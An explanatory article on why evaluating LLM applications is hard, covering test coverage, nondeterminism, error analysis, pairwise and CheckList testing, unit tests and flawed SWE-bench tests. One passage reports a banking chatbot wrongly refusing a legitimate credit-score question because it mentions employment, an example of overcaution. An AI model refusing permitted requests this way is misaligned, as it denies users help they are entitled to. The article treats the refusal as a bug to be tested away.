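# Why evaluating large language model applications is hard: test coverage, cost and the choice of metrics

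## What is being tested, and why ordinary software tests fall short

Evaluating a large language model (LLM) application means running it on chosen inputs and judging the outputs, to learn whether the product does its job and whether the latest change made it better or worse. An LLM is a program trained on a very large body of text that writes new text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM application is a product built around an LLM, including its prompts, documents, tools and interface. Examples include customer service chatbots and tools that draft clinical notes or write code. Teams often rent a model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of training their own. They send text to the model and get text back through an API (an interface through which one program calls another).

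Such a product can be very small. OpenAI's *Working with evals* gives the example of one that sorts support tickets. Its prompt, the text the model receives, consists of an instruction to label the ticket Hardware, Software or Other, and a user's message about a monitor that won't turn on. Most products need more. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You’re Skimping On*, teams typically start by rewording the prompt, add a search over company data if the task calls for it, and train the model further on examples of the task (fine-tuning) if the results are still disappointing. The design with a search step is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever finds passages, and a language model, the generator, uses them to answer. An agent is a language model that works in several steps and uses tools, for instance to look up an order and then cancel it.

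A hypothetical assistant answers employees' questions from company documents. Someone asks how much notice parental leave requires. The retriever pulls three passages from the staff handbook, a few lines of code combine them with the question and a standing instruction, and the model writes a reply. The full record of that interaction, including the question, the passages, any tool calls and the reply, is a trace. A test case is one input together with a way to tell whether the output is acceptable. In this example, the input is the parental-leave question, and the reply must give the handbook's figure of twelve weeks. A team's test suite is the collection of test cases it runs on its own application.

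### Testing a model and testing a product

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually public, that people use to compare models or systems. Benchmark scores are little help in judging a particular product. hamel.dev's guide *AI Evals* gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. The company needs to know whether the agent picked the right order and whether it waited for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer the order was cancelled. A high score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, is little evidence of either, because the benchmark is run without access to the company's systems.

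A product can also get worse while its model stays the same. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained for six weeks about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three changes in the product and reports that the API and the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes) were unaffected. A benchmark run on the model alone would therefore have missed the decline. In March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. In April it added an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, and withdrew it four days later. Anthropic acknowledged that neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

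A benchmark also comes with its own tasks and scoring rule, while a product team has to supply both. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, an interview study with 19 practitioners, separate three decisions that people often treat as one: what quality matters, how to measure it, and what score is good enough. In their example, the quality is accuracy. One way to measure it is the F1 score, which combines the share of the items a system finds that are correct with the share of all correct items that it finds. "F1 above 0.95" is a threshold, and a team can't determine from the formula whether 0.95 is the right number for its users.

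For the documents assistant, the quality might be that answers agree with current company policy. The team could measure this by asking a personnel specialist to mark a sample of answers right or wrong, or by counting how often employees click a thumbs-down button. The two measures will disagree. An employee who gets a confident but outdated answer about parental leave has no reason to click, so clicks can be rare even when the policy answers are wrong. Demanding 95% satisfied users instead of 90% would not help, because satisfaction doesn't measure whether answers match the policy. Practitioners do confuse these levels. Van der Maden and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which people asked about their quality goals talked about perplexity, a statistic of how well a model predicts text.

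### Four differences from ordinary software

Ordinary software is easier to test than an LLM application. Much of the testing consists of unit tests, which are small automatic checks, written in code, that pass or fail. If a payroll function converts days of leave into hours, a unit test can give it 3 and check that it returns 24, and that test stays valid for years. This works because of four conditions that LLM applications don't meet: the function returns the same result every time, only one result is right, the possible inputs fall into a few known classes, and the code changes only when the team changes it.

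The same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. A model computes a probability for each possible next token and then draws one, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. Outputs can vary even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

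The cause was the load on the server. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. A server that processes requests together changes that order depending on how many there are. When two tokens are almost equally probable, those last digits can determine which one is chosen, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. A team that rents its model can rarely install such software and may not even be able to set the temperature to 0. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not allow temperature 0 while reasoning is on. A single pass or failure is therefore only a sample of what the application does.

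Even if the assistant always gave the same reply to the same question, the tester would have no single correct answer to check it against. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that testers use the word "oracle" for whatever tells them whether a test passed. For the payroll function, the oracle is the number 24. For the assistant, "Twelve weeks" and "Please tell your manager at least 12 weeks before the leave starts" are both right, but a comparison with one stored answer would reject the other. Counting shared words can accept wrong answers, because "You need not tell your manager 12 weeks before the leave starts" has nearly all the right words and the wrong meaning. Whether a reply is acceptable can also depend on the reader. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a product manager and a technical lead may need different replies to the same query.

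Some applications don't have this difficulty. In *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, an older letter to developers, Andrew Ng considers a tool that extracts a candidate's latest job title from a résumé. A team can label a set of résumés by hand and count how often the tool's output matches the labels, which costs money but is otherwise simple. The team can't score summaries of customer emails this way, or most of the assistant's answers.

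Natural-language inputs are also hard to cover with tests. A form field that accepts ages from 18 to 65 needs only a handful of tests, such as 17, 18, 65, 66 and an empty field, because the values in between should all behave alike. A text box has no such boundaries, and *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how to design a test suite with meaningful coverage of natural-language inputs as an open question. Inputs with the same meaning may also produce different outputs. For gpt-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that distinct outputs made up about 24% of runs when the input stayed the same at temperature 0, and 57% when the input varied slightly. A different output is not necessarily worse, but somebody has to check it. Users will also ask questions that the team never imagined,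 and according to MIT Sloan Management Review, these are likely to be much more varied than any suite a team makes up before launch.

Finally, the provider can change the model that an application uses. Programmers choose which numbered version of an ordinary software library to use and when to upgrade. A rented model runs on the provider's machines, and its name may be an alias, which the provider can reassign to a different model. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Changelog* recorded that gpt-5.6 was an alias for gpt-5.6-sol. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, traced the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in nineteen months. All nine providers in their sample also offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version each alias currently stands for.

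A team should use the versioned name where it can, but the model's behaviour may still change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 model endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes, at seven of the providers. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, while 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models, which any company can download and host. These are statistical inferences that no provider confirmed, although one, Nebius, replied that it makes changes regularly. Faults can also change the responses a team receives. In August 2025 a routing error sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, 16% of them in the worst hour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* acknowledges that the company's evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting.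 Providers also retire old versions. OpenAI set shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several models in its GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 series.

These differences make one another worse. Chishti and colleagues saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass all its tests one day and fail one the next, and took this as a hint that the provider had silently changed something. They ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the failure equally well.

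### What line coverage measures

Programmers have a standard figure for how thorough a test suite is. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. A low figure is bad news for any program, since a test cannot reveal a fault in a line that it never runs. Here is a simplified version of the assistant's code:

```
def answer(question):
    passages = search(documents, question)
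    prompt = INSTRUCTION + passages + question
    reply = model(prompt)
    save_trace(question, passages, reply)
    return reply
```

One question about parental leave runs every line of the application's code, which brings line coverage to 100%. Ten thousand more questions cannot raise it, whether they concern travel expenses in Polish or a benefit that the company does not offer. The model processes each question differently, but the code calls it from a single line. The team therefore learns almost nothing about the answers from high line coverage. It needs another kind of coverage, the share of situations arising in real use that the test suite represents.

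Line coverage is still useful for the code around the model, and a real product has a lot of that code. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, recommend conventional unit tests for it, for example to check that it reads the right fields from a reply. Developers do less of this than one would hope. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined the code that depends on model output in ten widely used open-source agents. The existing tests ran an average of 44% of those lines. They also had a mutation score of 34%, which is the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests caught. In the best-tested agent, Kimi Code, tests ran 93% of the lines but missed 29% of the planted faults. Fixing all these gaps would still not tell a team whether its assistant gives employees the right answer.

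### Counting the situations for a small product

Suppose the assistant's documents cover 12 topics, from parental leave to travel expenses. Four kinds of employee use it: office staff, warehouse staff, managers and contractors, and the rules differ between them. They write in English, German or Polish, and their messages are short, medium or long. The answer is either in the documents or missing from them, in which case the assistant should admit that it found nothing. These invented figures describe a modest product, and they multiply to

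12 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 864 combinations.

People ask the same thing in different words, and outputs vary between runs. Testing ten phrasings of each combination, with five runs per phrasing, would take 864 × 10 × 5 = 43,200 runs. If a person needs two minutes to read each answer and check it against the documents, the review would take 1,440 hours, or 36 working weeks of 40 hours, in addition to the price of running the model. The team would have to repeat the review after every change to the prompt, and the provider might well replace the model before the review was finished.

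Even this count leaves out many things, such as spelling mistakes, questions that refer back to an earlier reply, and pairs of documents that contradict each other. Each additional yes-or-no distinction doubles the total. Exhaustive testing is therefore impossible even for a product this small, so the team has to choose which situations to test.

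## Choosing which situations the tests must cover

Once a product has users, a team can find situations to test by looking at where the product already fails. In error analysis, the team reads traces, notes what went wrong, groups the notes into failure types and counts the failures of each type. hamel.dev calls this the most important activity in evaluation. The site's procedure comes from its authors' own projects and from teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers.

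### From traces to test cases

Suppose the documents assistant has had users for a month. A personnel specialist who knows the company's policies reads a random sample of 300 traces and writes a short note wherever something is wrong, such as "quotes last year's handbook" or "gives a warehouse worker the office rule". If several things go wrong in one trace, the specialist notes the first, because early mistakes often cause later ones. For example, if the retriever finds the wrong passage, the answer will usually be wrong too. The notes should include problems unrelated to the model, such as a missing link to an application form, but leave out theories about causes. According to hamel.dev, people who postpone the diagnosis write better notes and get through more traces.

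The site also advises against writing detailed criteria first. Reviewers checking items on a list overlook problems that aren't on it. Their idea of a good answer also changes as they read, an effect known as criteria drift. In one of the site's examples, a support agent follows company policy by passing refund requests to a human, and the team realises how much this frustrates customers only after reading a few conversations.

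Next, the specialist groups similar notes and counts each group. In this invented result, 60 of the 300 traces contain a failure, and the failures fall into 14 types:

| Failure type | Count |
|---|---|
| Uses an outdated document | 17 |
| Applies the rules for another group of employees | 11 |
| Reports finding nothing although the documents have the answer | 9 |
| Leaves out a deadline or condition | 6 |
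| Replies in the wrong language | 4 |
| Invents a benefit | 3 |
| Merges two policies | 2 |
| Gives a broken link | 2 |
| Six further types, including a reply that revealed a colleague's sick leave | 1 each |

A language model can do some of the searching and grouping, but hamel.dev recommends that a person first annotate at least 30 traces alone, because early suggestions could bias their judgement. The model then looks for similar failures in the remaining traces, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. The review ends when new traces no longer reveal new failure types or change the existing ones. The site's rule of thumb is to review at least 100 traces.

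The team then decides which types of failure deserve test cases. Answers from outdated documents do because there were 17 of them. The reply about a colleague's sick leave occurred only once, but it also needs test cases because a second one could lead to a lawsuit. Other failures only need a fix. If the prompt never told the model to reply in the language of the question, the team should add that instruction before spending time on tests.

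For the outdated documents, the team can reuse an employee's original question, require the current figure in the answer, and add similar questions about other policies that changed this year. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests checking such cases by having two specialists judge the same output separately. If their verdicts differ, the test case needs more work.

Anthropic also warns against testing only the cases where a behaviour should occur, or only those where it shouldn't. Its tests for web search in its chatbot included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, the team might have ended up with a model that searches for almost everything. The same risk applies to fixing the assistant's nine failures to find an existing answer. A prompt that discourages "I found nothing"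 could lead the model to make up answers when the documents don't contain one, so the suite needs both questions that the documents answer and questions that they don't.

The team adds a test case whenever a new failure turns up in production, so the suite keeps growing, along with the work of running and maintaining it. When a test always passes, hamel.dev suggests running it less often or retiring it, starting with the most expensive tests. Anthropic keeps such tests running to catch old failures that come back. Tests that cost almost nothing to run can stay in the suite.

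### Estimating what is still unseen

Six of the 14 failure types turned up only once, which suggests that there are more to find. The Good–Turing estimate puts a number on this. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. If n₁ is the number of types that appeared exactly once among n failures, then

share of further failures that will be of a new type ≈ n₁ / n = 6 / 60 = 10%.

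To see why, suppose that each of the 60 failures in turn is the newest, and that the team has already seen the other 59. Six of the 60 would be of a new type, because each is the only failure of its type. The 60 failures came from 300 traces, so the team should expect a new type of failure in about 6/300, or 2%, of interactions.

All of this assumes that future use resembles the sample. The 10% no longer applies if the company opens an office in Prague and employees start asking questions in Czech, or if the provider replaces the model.

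The estimate also requires a random sample. Someone who reads only traces with a thumbs-down, or lets a model pick the most varied ones, will encounter new types at a different rate than users do. hamel.dev recommends including some random traces in every batch anyway, and the team can compute the estimate from those alone.

The result also depends on how the specialist groups the failures. Sorting the outdated answers by topic could produce several types with one failure each and raise the estimate. Putting the six single failures into one group called "other" would lower it to zero. Even with sensible groups, six is a small count, so the true share could easily be 5% or 15%. The estimate also does not measure how serious the unseen failures are.

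Fixing failures also changes the percentage that come from unseen types. If the team eliminates the types that account for half of all failures, unseen types will make up about 20% of the remaining failures, even though users encounter them no more often than before.

### What each source of cases leaves out

Production traces are not the only source of test cases, and each source has its own gaps:

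| Source | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Production traces | Real wording, and how often each situation arises | Rare situations, if the sample is small; people who don't use the product yet |
| Support tickets and bug reports | Failures that bothered someone enough to report them | Failures that users didn't notice or report |
| Experts | Rules, exceptions, and rare but costly cases | Ordinary users' wording; rules so familiar that experts forget to mention them |
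| Synthetic inputs, which a language model writes | Any situation on request, even before launch | How common each situation is; the quirks of specialised documents and of less common languages |

Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start, and suggests that teams look for these failures in their bug tracker and support queue. The reports there skew toward severe problems and, like thumbs-down clicks, miss errors that users don't notice.

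The failure rate on synthetic inputs depends heavily on what kind of inputs the team requests. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, tested this with a model that moderated online comments under fixed, simulated policies. The model got 3% wrong when they had another model write typical comments, and 64% wrong when they requested comments that would be hard or ambiguous under the current prompt. The hard comments are much better for finding failures, but the pass rate on them doesn't show how often the model would be right in ordinary use.

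A product with no users has no production traces. Its developers can start with the checks they already do by hand, use the product extensively themselves, and ask colleagues or friends to try it. They can add synthetic inputs and run everything through the complete application to get traces for a first error analysis. The work the product is meant to replace may also have left records. The personnel department's inbox, for instance, probably holds years of questions about parental leave, with the specialists' answers. People may phrase an email differently from a message to a chatbot, so the team should compare these cases with real traces as soon as it has some.

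### Turning a company's requirements into tasks

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents built from records of this kind. It has 94 tasks from seven companies, in fields such as finance, healthcare and procurement. In one task, the agent receives 24 résumés and must choose six candidates for a first interview. The scoring compares its choices with the company's actual interview decisions.

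The researchers first looked for companies with real tasks and experts who could help define a good result. They then spent about a month with each company, in online meetings and visits, because the first description of a task usually left out most of its difficulty. For example, a clinical data company first said it needed to convert Word documents to JSON, a format for structured data. In the meetings, the researchers learned that someone also had to identify the phases of a clinical trial, extract the rules that trigger each step, match them to fields in a form and check the constraints. The researchers and the company agreed on a part of the work that could stand alone as a task, and the company's experts supplied or confirmed the reference answers.

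Next, the company put each task into a standard package with an instruction, input files, settings and a scoring script. Finally, the researchers ran agents on the tasks and revised the tasks with the company, three or four times on average. Several companies raised their standards as the agents improved.

Lu and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions as vague as the originals, because clarifying everything would have removed what makes the work hard. This seems to contradict Anthropic's view that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. A product team can often satisfy both by keeping the user's message vague while defining clearly what counts as a correct answer. For example, an answer to the vague question "When do I have to tell you about the baby?" is wrong if it leaves out the twelve weeks.

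A product's score depends heavily on which tasks the test suite includes. Across 14 combinations of model and agent product from early 2026, scores averaged 30 out of 100 on human resources tasks and 62 on technology research tasks.

Few start-ups test this thoroughly. Lu and colleagues also surveyed 27 AI product companies affiliated with a start-up accelerator between December 2025 and January 2026. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and nine relied on a small set of reference examples that people inspected by hand. Only three had a structured test set with automated scoring, while six compared versions on live users. Seventeen reported low confidence that a new model or prompt had made their product better, and two reported none. In 19 of the companies, developers did the testing alongside their other work. The survey covered a small group of young companies, and 23 of the 50 invited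 did not respond.

### Filling gaps by naming dimensions

Asking a language model for "test questions" tends to produce generic, repetitive ones. hamel.dev recommends naming the dimensions along which questions differ, starting with those where the team expects failures. For the documents assistant, these could be the five counted earlier: topic, kind of employee, language, length, and whether the documents contain the answer.

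The team writes about 20 combinations by hand, such as a short question in English from warehouse staff about parental leave, with the answer in the documents. A model then adds more combinations, and the team removes any that make no sense. In a separate request, the model turns each combination into a message, for instance "how much notice for baby leave". Splitting the work into two requests makes the phrasing less repetitive.

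The five dimensions allow 864 combinations, but the team doesn't have to test them all. In pairwise testing, every two values from different dimensions occur together in at least one test case. There are 197 such pairs here. Each case covers ten of them at once, because it combines its topic with an employee group, its topic with a language, and so on. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, gives the minimum number of cases as the product of the two largest numbers of values. For the assistant this is 12 × 4 = 48, since each of the 12 topics must meet each of the four employee groups, and one case can hold only one such pair. In this example, 48 well-chosen cases are also enough. Four of them concern parental leave:

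| Employee | Language | Length | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff | English | Short | In the documents |
| Warehouse staff | German | Long | Missing |
| Manager | Polish | Medium | In the documents |
| Contractor | English | Short | Missing |

The reason for concentrating on pairs comes from ordinary software, where one or two input values trigger most failures and combinations of three or more account for progressively fewer, according to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST also warns that testing pairs alone is not enough. Suppose only the Polish translation of the warehouse handbook has the wrong figure for parental leave. That failure appears only when three values occur together, and the 48 cases miss it because the warehouse worker in the table writes in German. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 12 × 4 × 3 = 144 cases.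 Phrasing matters too, so a pair that passes once may fail when the question is worded differently.

Pairwise testing also cannot reveal a dimension that nobody listed. The company's folders may contain both last year's and this year's version of some policies. If the team never thought of this, the 48 questions might all concern policies with a single version. The suite would then pass while employees kept receiving outdated answers, the most common failure in the invented error analysis. Once the team finds the missing dimension in real traces, adding it as a yes-or-no dimension leaves the minimum number of questions needed to cover all pairs at 48.

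### The CheckList grid

An older method adds tests that don't require a known correct answer. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, developed CheckList for the language software of the time, including models that label a sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Testers fill in a grid. Its rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names, spelling mistakes or the order of events. Its columns are three types of test, which also work for the documents assistant:

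| Test type | Example from 2020 | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a simple input with a known answer | "The food is not poor" must count as positive or neutral | A plain question about parental leave must get the answer twelve weeks |
| Invariance: a change that should make no difference | Naming a different city must not change the label | A typing error in "parental" must not change the figure |
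| Directional expectation: a change that should have a known effect | Adding "You are lame" must not make the label more positive | Removing the handbook from the search must lead to "I found nothing" |

For the second and third types, the tester compares two outputs and needs no correct answer for either. With an LLM application, the tester should compare the meaning of the outputs and repeat the runs.

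Testers can produce many cases from one template. To vary the sentence "I didn't love the food", they list negations, verbs and nouns, and a program generates every combination. Such tests exposed failures that an average score had hidden. BERT, a research model, was right on 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of tests like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Commercial models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of them. Those models are long out of date, but an average over a team's own suite can similarly hide a weakness.

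Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Participants without help wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those who received a list of capabilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 bugs, and those who also received templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 bugs. Most of the gain in bugs came with the list of capabilities, although six people per group is too few for a precise comparison. The list also helped experts. In a five-hour session, the Microsoft team behind one of the commercial models thought of about 30 tests and found many unknown bugs in a product that it had already tested extensively.

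### Growing the suite together with the prompt

Filling in a grid is harder when the team hasn't yet decided what a right answer is. Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners who were building products such as banking chatbots and tools that summarise calls. Their test sets, often informal lists in a shared document, contained easy and hard questions, questions outside the product's purpose, and requests that could embarrass the company. The practitioners kept discovering unexpected cases, added a rule to the prompt for each, and tried a few inputs to see whether it worked. One had spent two months just adjusting prompts.

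The researchers built a system in which each failure leads to both a new rule and new test cases. They illustrate it with a banking chatbot that should answer only financial questions. A language model reads the chatbot's prompt and writes inputs likely to be difficult, such as a question about managing one's credit score while applying for jobs. If the chatbot refuses because the question mentions employment, the developer marks the refusal as wrong and explains that questions about credit scores deserve an answer whatever the context. The system then generates three similar questions, and the developer labels the replies to see whether the explanation holds beyond the original case. Next, the system suggests a new rule for the prompt, which the developer can edit or reject. Finally, it adds all the labelled questions to the test suite and runs the new prompt on the whole suite. A model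 judge, a language model that grades another model's output, proposes the verdicts, and the developer can correct them.

In a study, 16 university students wrote rules for moderating comments, using this system and a plain prompt editor for up to ten minutes each. They ended up with an average of 14.2 test cases using the system and 7.9 using the editor. About 52% of the test inputs exposed a failure with the system, compared with 27% with the editor. The final prompts written with the system also matched the participants' own judgements of 20 new comments more closely, with an F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.56.

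The experiment can't show how much of this came from growing the test suite, because the system also wrote inputs and suggested rules, which the plain editor didn't do. Coverage also rose only modestly. Lee and Kahng sorted the test inputs by 24 characteristics, such as who a comment attacks and how harshly. The larger suites covered 13.8 of these on average and the smaller ones 11.7, even though the larger suites had nearly twice as many cases.

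### Whether to write tests before seeing failures

Programmers often write the tests for a new feature before the feature itself, but specialists disagree about whether to do this for LLM applications. The guidance on hamel.dev is "Generally no", because an LLM can fail in more ways than a team can predict, and tests for imagined errors waste effort. The guidance includes an exception for rules where it is clear in advance what counts as success, such as never mentioning a competitor.

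*An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, a blog essay, takes the other side, arguing that a team that defines success before it builds a feature can measure the first simple prompt and every change after that. Anthropic also recommends starting with tests, partly because two engineers can interpret the same specification differently in unusual cases. It also writes tests for tasks that its agents can't do yet. Running these tests on a new model quickly shows which of the tasks have become possible.

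The two sides have a lot in common. The essay's own procedure begins with looking at data, and Anthropic wants the first test cases to come from real failures. Both sides argue from experience and cite no comparison of teams that worked in different ways. The CheckList study offers some support for planning ahead, since participants with a list of capabilities found more bugs, but they were testing a finished model and could see how it responded. The experience of the companies that raised their standards while working on AlphaEval supports hamel.dev's point that criteria change once people see outputs.

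A sensible way to decide which tests to write first is to separate known requirements from guesses about failures. The team knows before it writes the first prompt that the documents assistant must never reveal a colleague's sick leave and must admit when it has found nothing, so it can write those tests straight away. It is much less likely to foresee that the assistant will merge two policies into one answer. It might instead spend a week on tests for rude replies before learning from the traces that the assistant is never rude.

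## Writing unit tests and finding what they miss

Checking an output with code costs almost nothing, so a team should do it wherever code can determine whether the output is acceptable. A unit test for an LLM application sends an input through the application and checks the output or its effects against conditions called assertions. Code can check that the output is valid JSON with every required field, that it contains no forbidden phrase, that an agent called the right tool with the right order number, or that a database record changed correctly.

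*Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) recommends running unit tests on every code change and having people or models grade outputs less often. The assertions in these tests can also run while the product is in use. If one fails, the application can have the model generate another reply before the user sees anything.

### Four tests for the documents assistant

Suppose the documents assistant returns each reply as JSON with two fields, the answer and the names of the documents it used. Suppose also that it can open a ticket with the personnel department when an employee wants to talk to someone. In the four tests below, `ask` sends a question through the complete application and returns the reply:

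```
def test_sources_are_current():
    reply = ask("How much notice does parental leave require?")
    assert all(s in CURRENT_DOCUMENTS for s in reply["sources"])

def test_notice_period():
    reply = ask("How much notice does parental leave require?")
    assert "12 weeks" in reply["answer"] or "twelve weeks" in reply["answer"]

def test_keeps_sick_leave_private():
    reply = ask("Why is Jana Novak away this week?")
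    assert "sick" not in reply["answer"]

def test_opens_one_ticket():
    before = count_tickets(employee=4417)
    ask("Please have someone from personnel call me.", employee=4417)
    assert count_tickets(employee=4417) == before + 1
```

The check on sources doesn't need a stored answer, so the team can also run it on every reply that real users get. It targets outdated documents, the most common failure in the invented error analysis. The ticket test counts records in the database instead of checking the wording of the reply, because the assistant might write "I've opened a ticket" without having opened one. It should run on a copy of the database so that the personnel department doesn't act on test tickets.

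Code could catch 32 of the 60 failures in that error analysis: the 17 answers from outdated documents, the 9 false reports of finding nothing (on questions that the team knows the documents answer), the 4 replies in the wrong language and the 2 broken links. Most of the other 28, such as an answer that merges two policies, need a person or a model judge to read the reply.

### The tests for Rechat's assistant

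Husain describes a real suite of this kind. Rechat makes software for real estate professionals, and its assistant, Lucy, lets them search listings and manage contacts by typing requests. The team improved Lucy quickly at first by refining its prompts. Progress then stalled because fixing one failure caused others, and the team had little way to assess Lucy beyond trying things out.

The team divided the product into features and each feature into scenarios. In the listing finder, the model turns a request such as "listings with more than 3 bedrooms less than $2M in San Jose, CA" into a database query. The three scenarios are that one listing, several listings or no listings match, and the assertion checks that the number of results fits the scenario. Husain calls this example oversimplified. A search in the wrong city could also return several listings and would then pass a check on the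 number alone.

Another test, used for every feature, searches each reply for text in the format of a UUID, the 36-character internal identifier that Rechat's database gives each record. Users shouldn't see UUIDs, and the prompt tells the model to leave them out. The test first deletes any text inside double curly braces, presumably because the interface replaces those placeholders before the user sees them, so a UUID inside one isn't an error.

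To test how Lucy handles contacts, the team asked a language model to write 50 pairs of instructions. The first instruction in a pair creates a contact, for example Emily Johnson with a phone number and an email address, and the second asks for her phone number. The test runs both and checks that the look-up finds exactly one record, so nobody has to write a correct answer for each pair. However, the test also passes if Lucy saves the wrong phone number, as long as the look-up finds one Emily Johnson.

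Generated test inputs need checking too. The sample pair in Rechat's prompt creates a contact called John and then looks up John Smith. If the model generating the inputs copied that pattern, an assistant that saved the name exactly as given could fail the test.

Rechat has hundreds of these tests and keeps updating them as users find new failures. Husain doesn't expect all of them to pass, and calls the pass rate a product decision that depends on which failures the team will tolerate. For the documents assistant, one failure of the sick-leave test should stop a release, but a few replies in the wrong language might not.

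### Checks that need no reference answer

Rechat's look-up test works because two actions have to agree. The team can test the documents assistant in the same way by rewording a question. They ask "How much notice does parental leave require?" and "notice for parental leave??", extract the figures from both replies and require them to match. This is a version of CheckList's invariance test. Since nobody has to look up the right figure, the team can apply it to hundreds of questions about every company policy.

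The team can also ask each question as a warehouse worker in both English and Polish and compare the answers. This would expose the mistranslated handbook that the 48 pairwise cases missed, even if nobody on the team reads Polish.

Two answers can agree and both be wrong. If the retriever finds last year's handbook both times, both replies will contain the same outdated figure and the test will pass. A mismatch can be ordinary variation between runs, so the team should also ask the original question several times to see how often the answers differ.

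Another check requires every number in the answer to appear in one of the retrieved passages. This catches invented figures, but it would also reject a helpful reply telling someone whose leave starts on 1 June that the deadline is 9 March. That date is correct because the deadline is twelve weeks before the leave starts, but it isn't in the handbook.

### Rejecting good outputs and accepting bad ones

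A test can go wrong by rejecting a good output or by accepting a bad one. All four tests for the assistant can do both:

| Test | A good output it rejects | A bad output it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources are current | An answer about last year's rules that correctly names last year's handbook | An answer that names no source |
| Notice period | "Twelve weeks" | "You don't have to give 12 weeks' notice" |
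| Sick leave stays private | "I can't discuss anyone's sick leave" | "She is recovering from surgery" |
| Opens one ticket | A reply that first asks which number to call | A ticket about the wrong subject |

Some of these are programming mistakes. The notice test rejects "Twelve weeks" because Python's string matching is case-sensitive, and the source test accepts an empty list because Python treats a condition on every item as true when there are no items. The sick-leave test has a deeper problem because it checks for a word, while the requirement is about what the reply reveals.

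The two errors push the pass rate in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out when a team compares two versions. Let g be the share of outputs that are good, r the share of good outputs that the tests reject, and a the share of bad outputs that they accept. Then

measured pass rate = g(1 − r) + (1 − g)a.

In an invented example, the tests wrongly fail r = 10% of good outputs and wrongly pass a = 20% of bad ones. If 90% of outputs are good, the measured pass rate is 0.81 + 0.02 = 83%. If a better prompt raises the share of good outputs to 95%, the measured rate is 0.855 + 0.01 = 86.5%. The measured gain is 3.5 points instead of 5 because the tests multiply every difference in the share of good outputs by 1 − r − a, which is 0.7 here.

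This assumes the error rates stay the same, but a new prompt can change them. If the assistant starts writing "84 days" instead of "12 weeks", the pass rate falls even though the answers are as good as before.

### Tests that reject correct code

The best measurements of these errors come from models that write code, because thousands of their solutions have gone through the same tests and engineers can check whether the results are right. Much of this work concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023. Each task comes from a problem report (an issue) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch must pass a set of the project's own tests, which the model doesn't see. Some of these tests, which the developers added with their own fix, fail until the issue is fixed. Others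 check that nothing else broke.

OpenAI knew some of the tests were unfair, so in 2024 it had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that many flaws remained. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

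The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict and required implementation details that the task didn't ask for. In 18.8%, they were too broad and checked features the description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI picked, which a strong model kept failing and which were therefore the most likely to have unfair tests. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The other 362 tasks could still have flaws. Because o3 solved them consistently, few can have tests that reject most correct solutions, but their tests might accept wrong ones.

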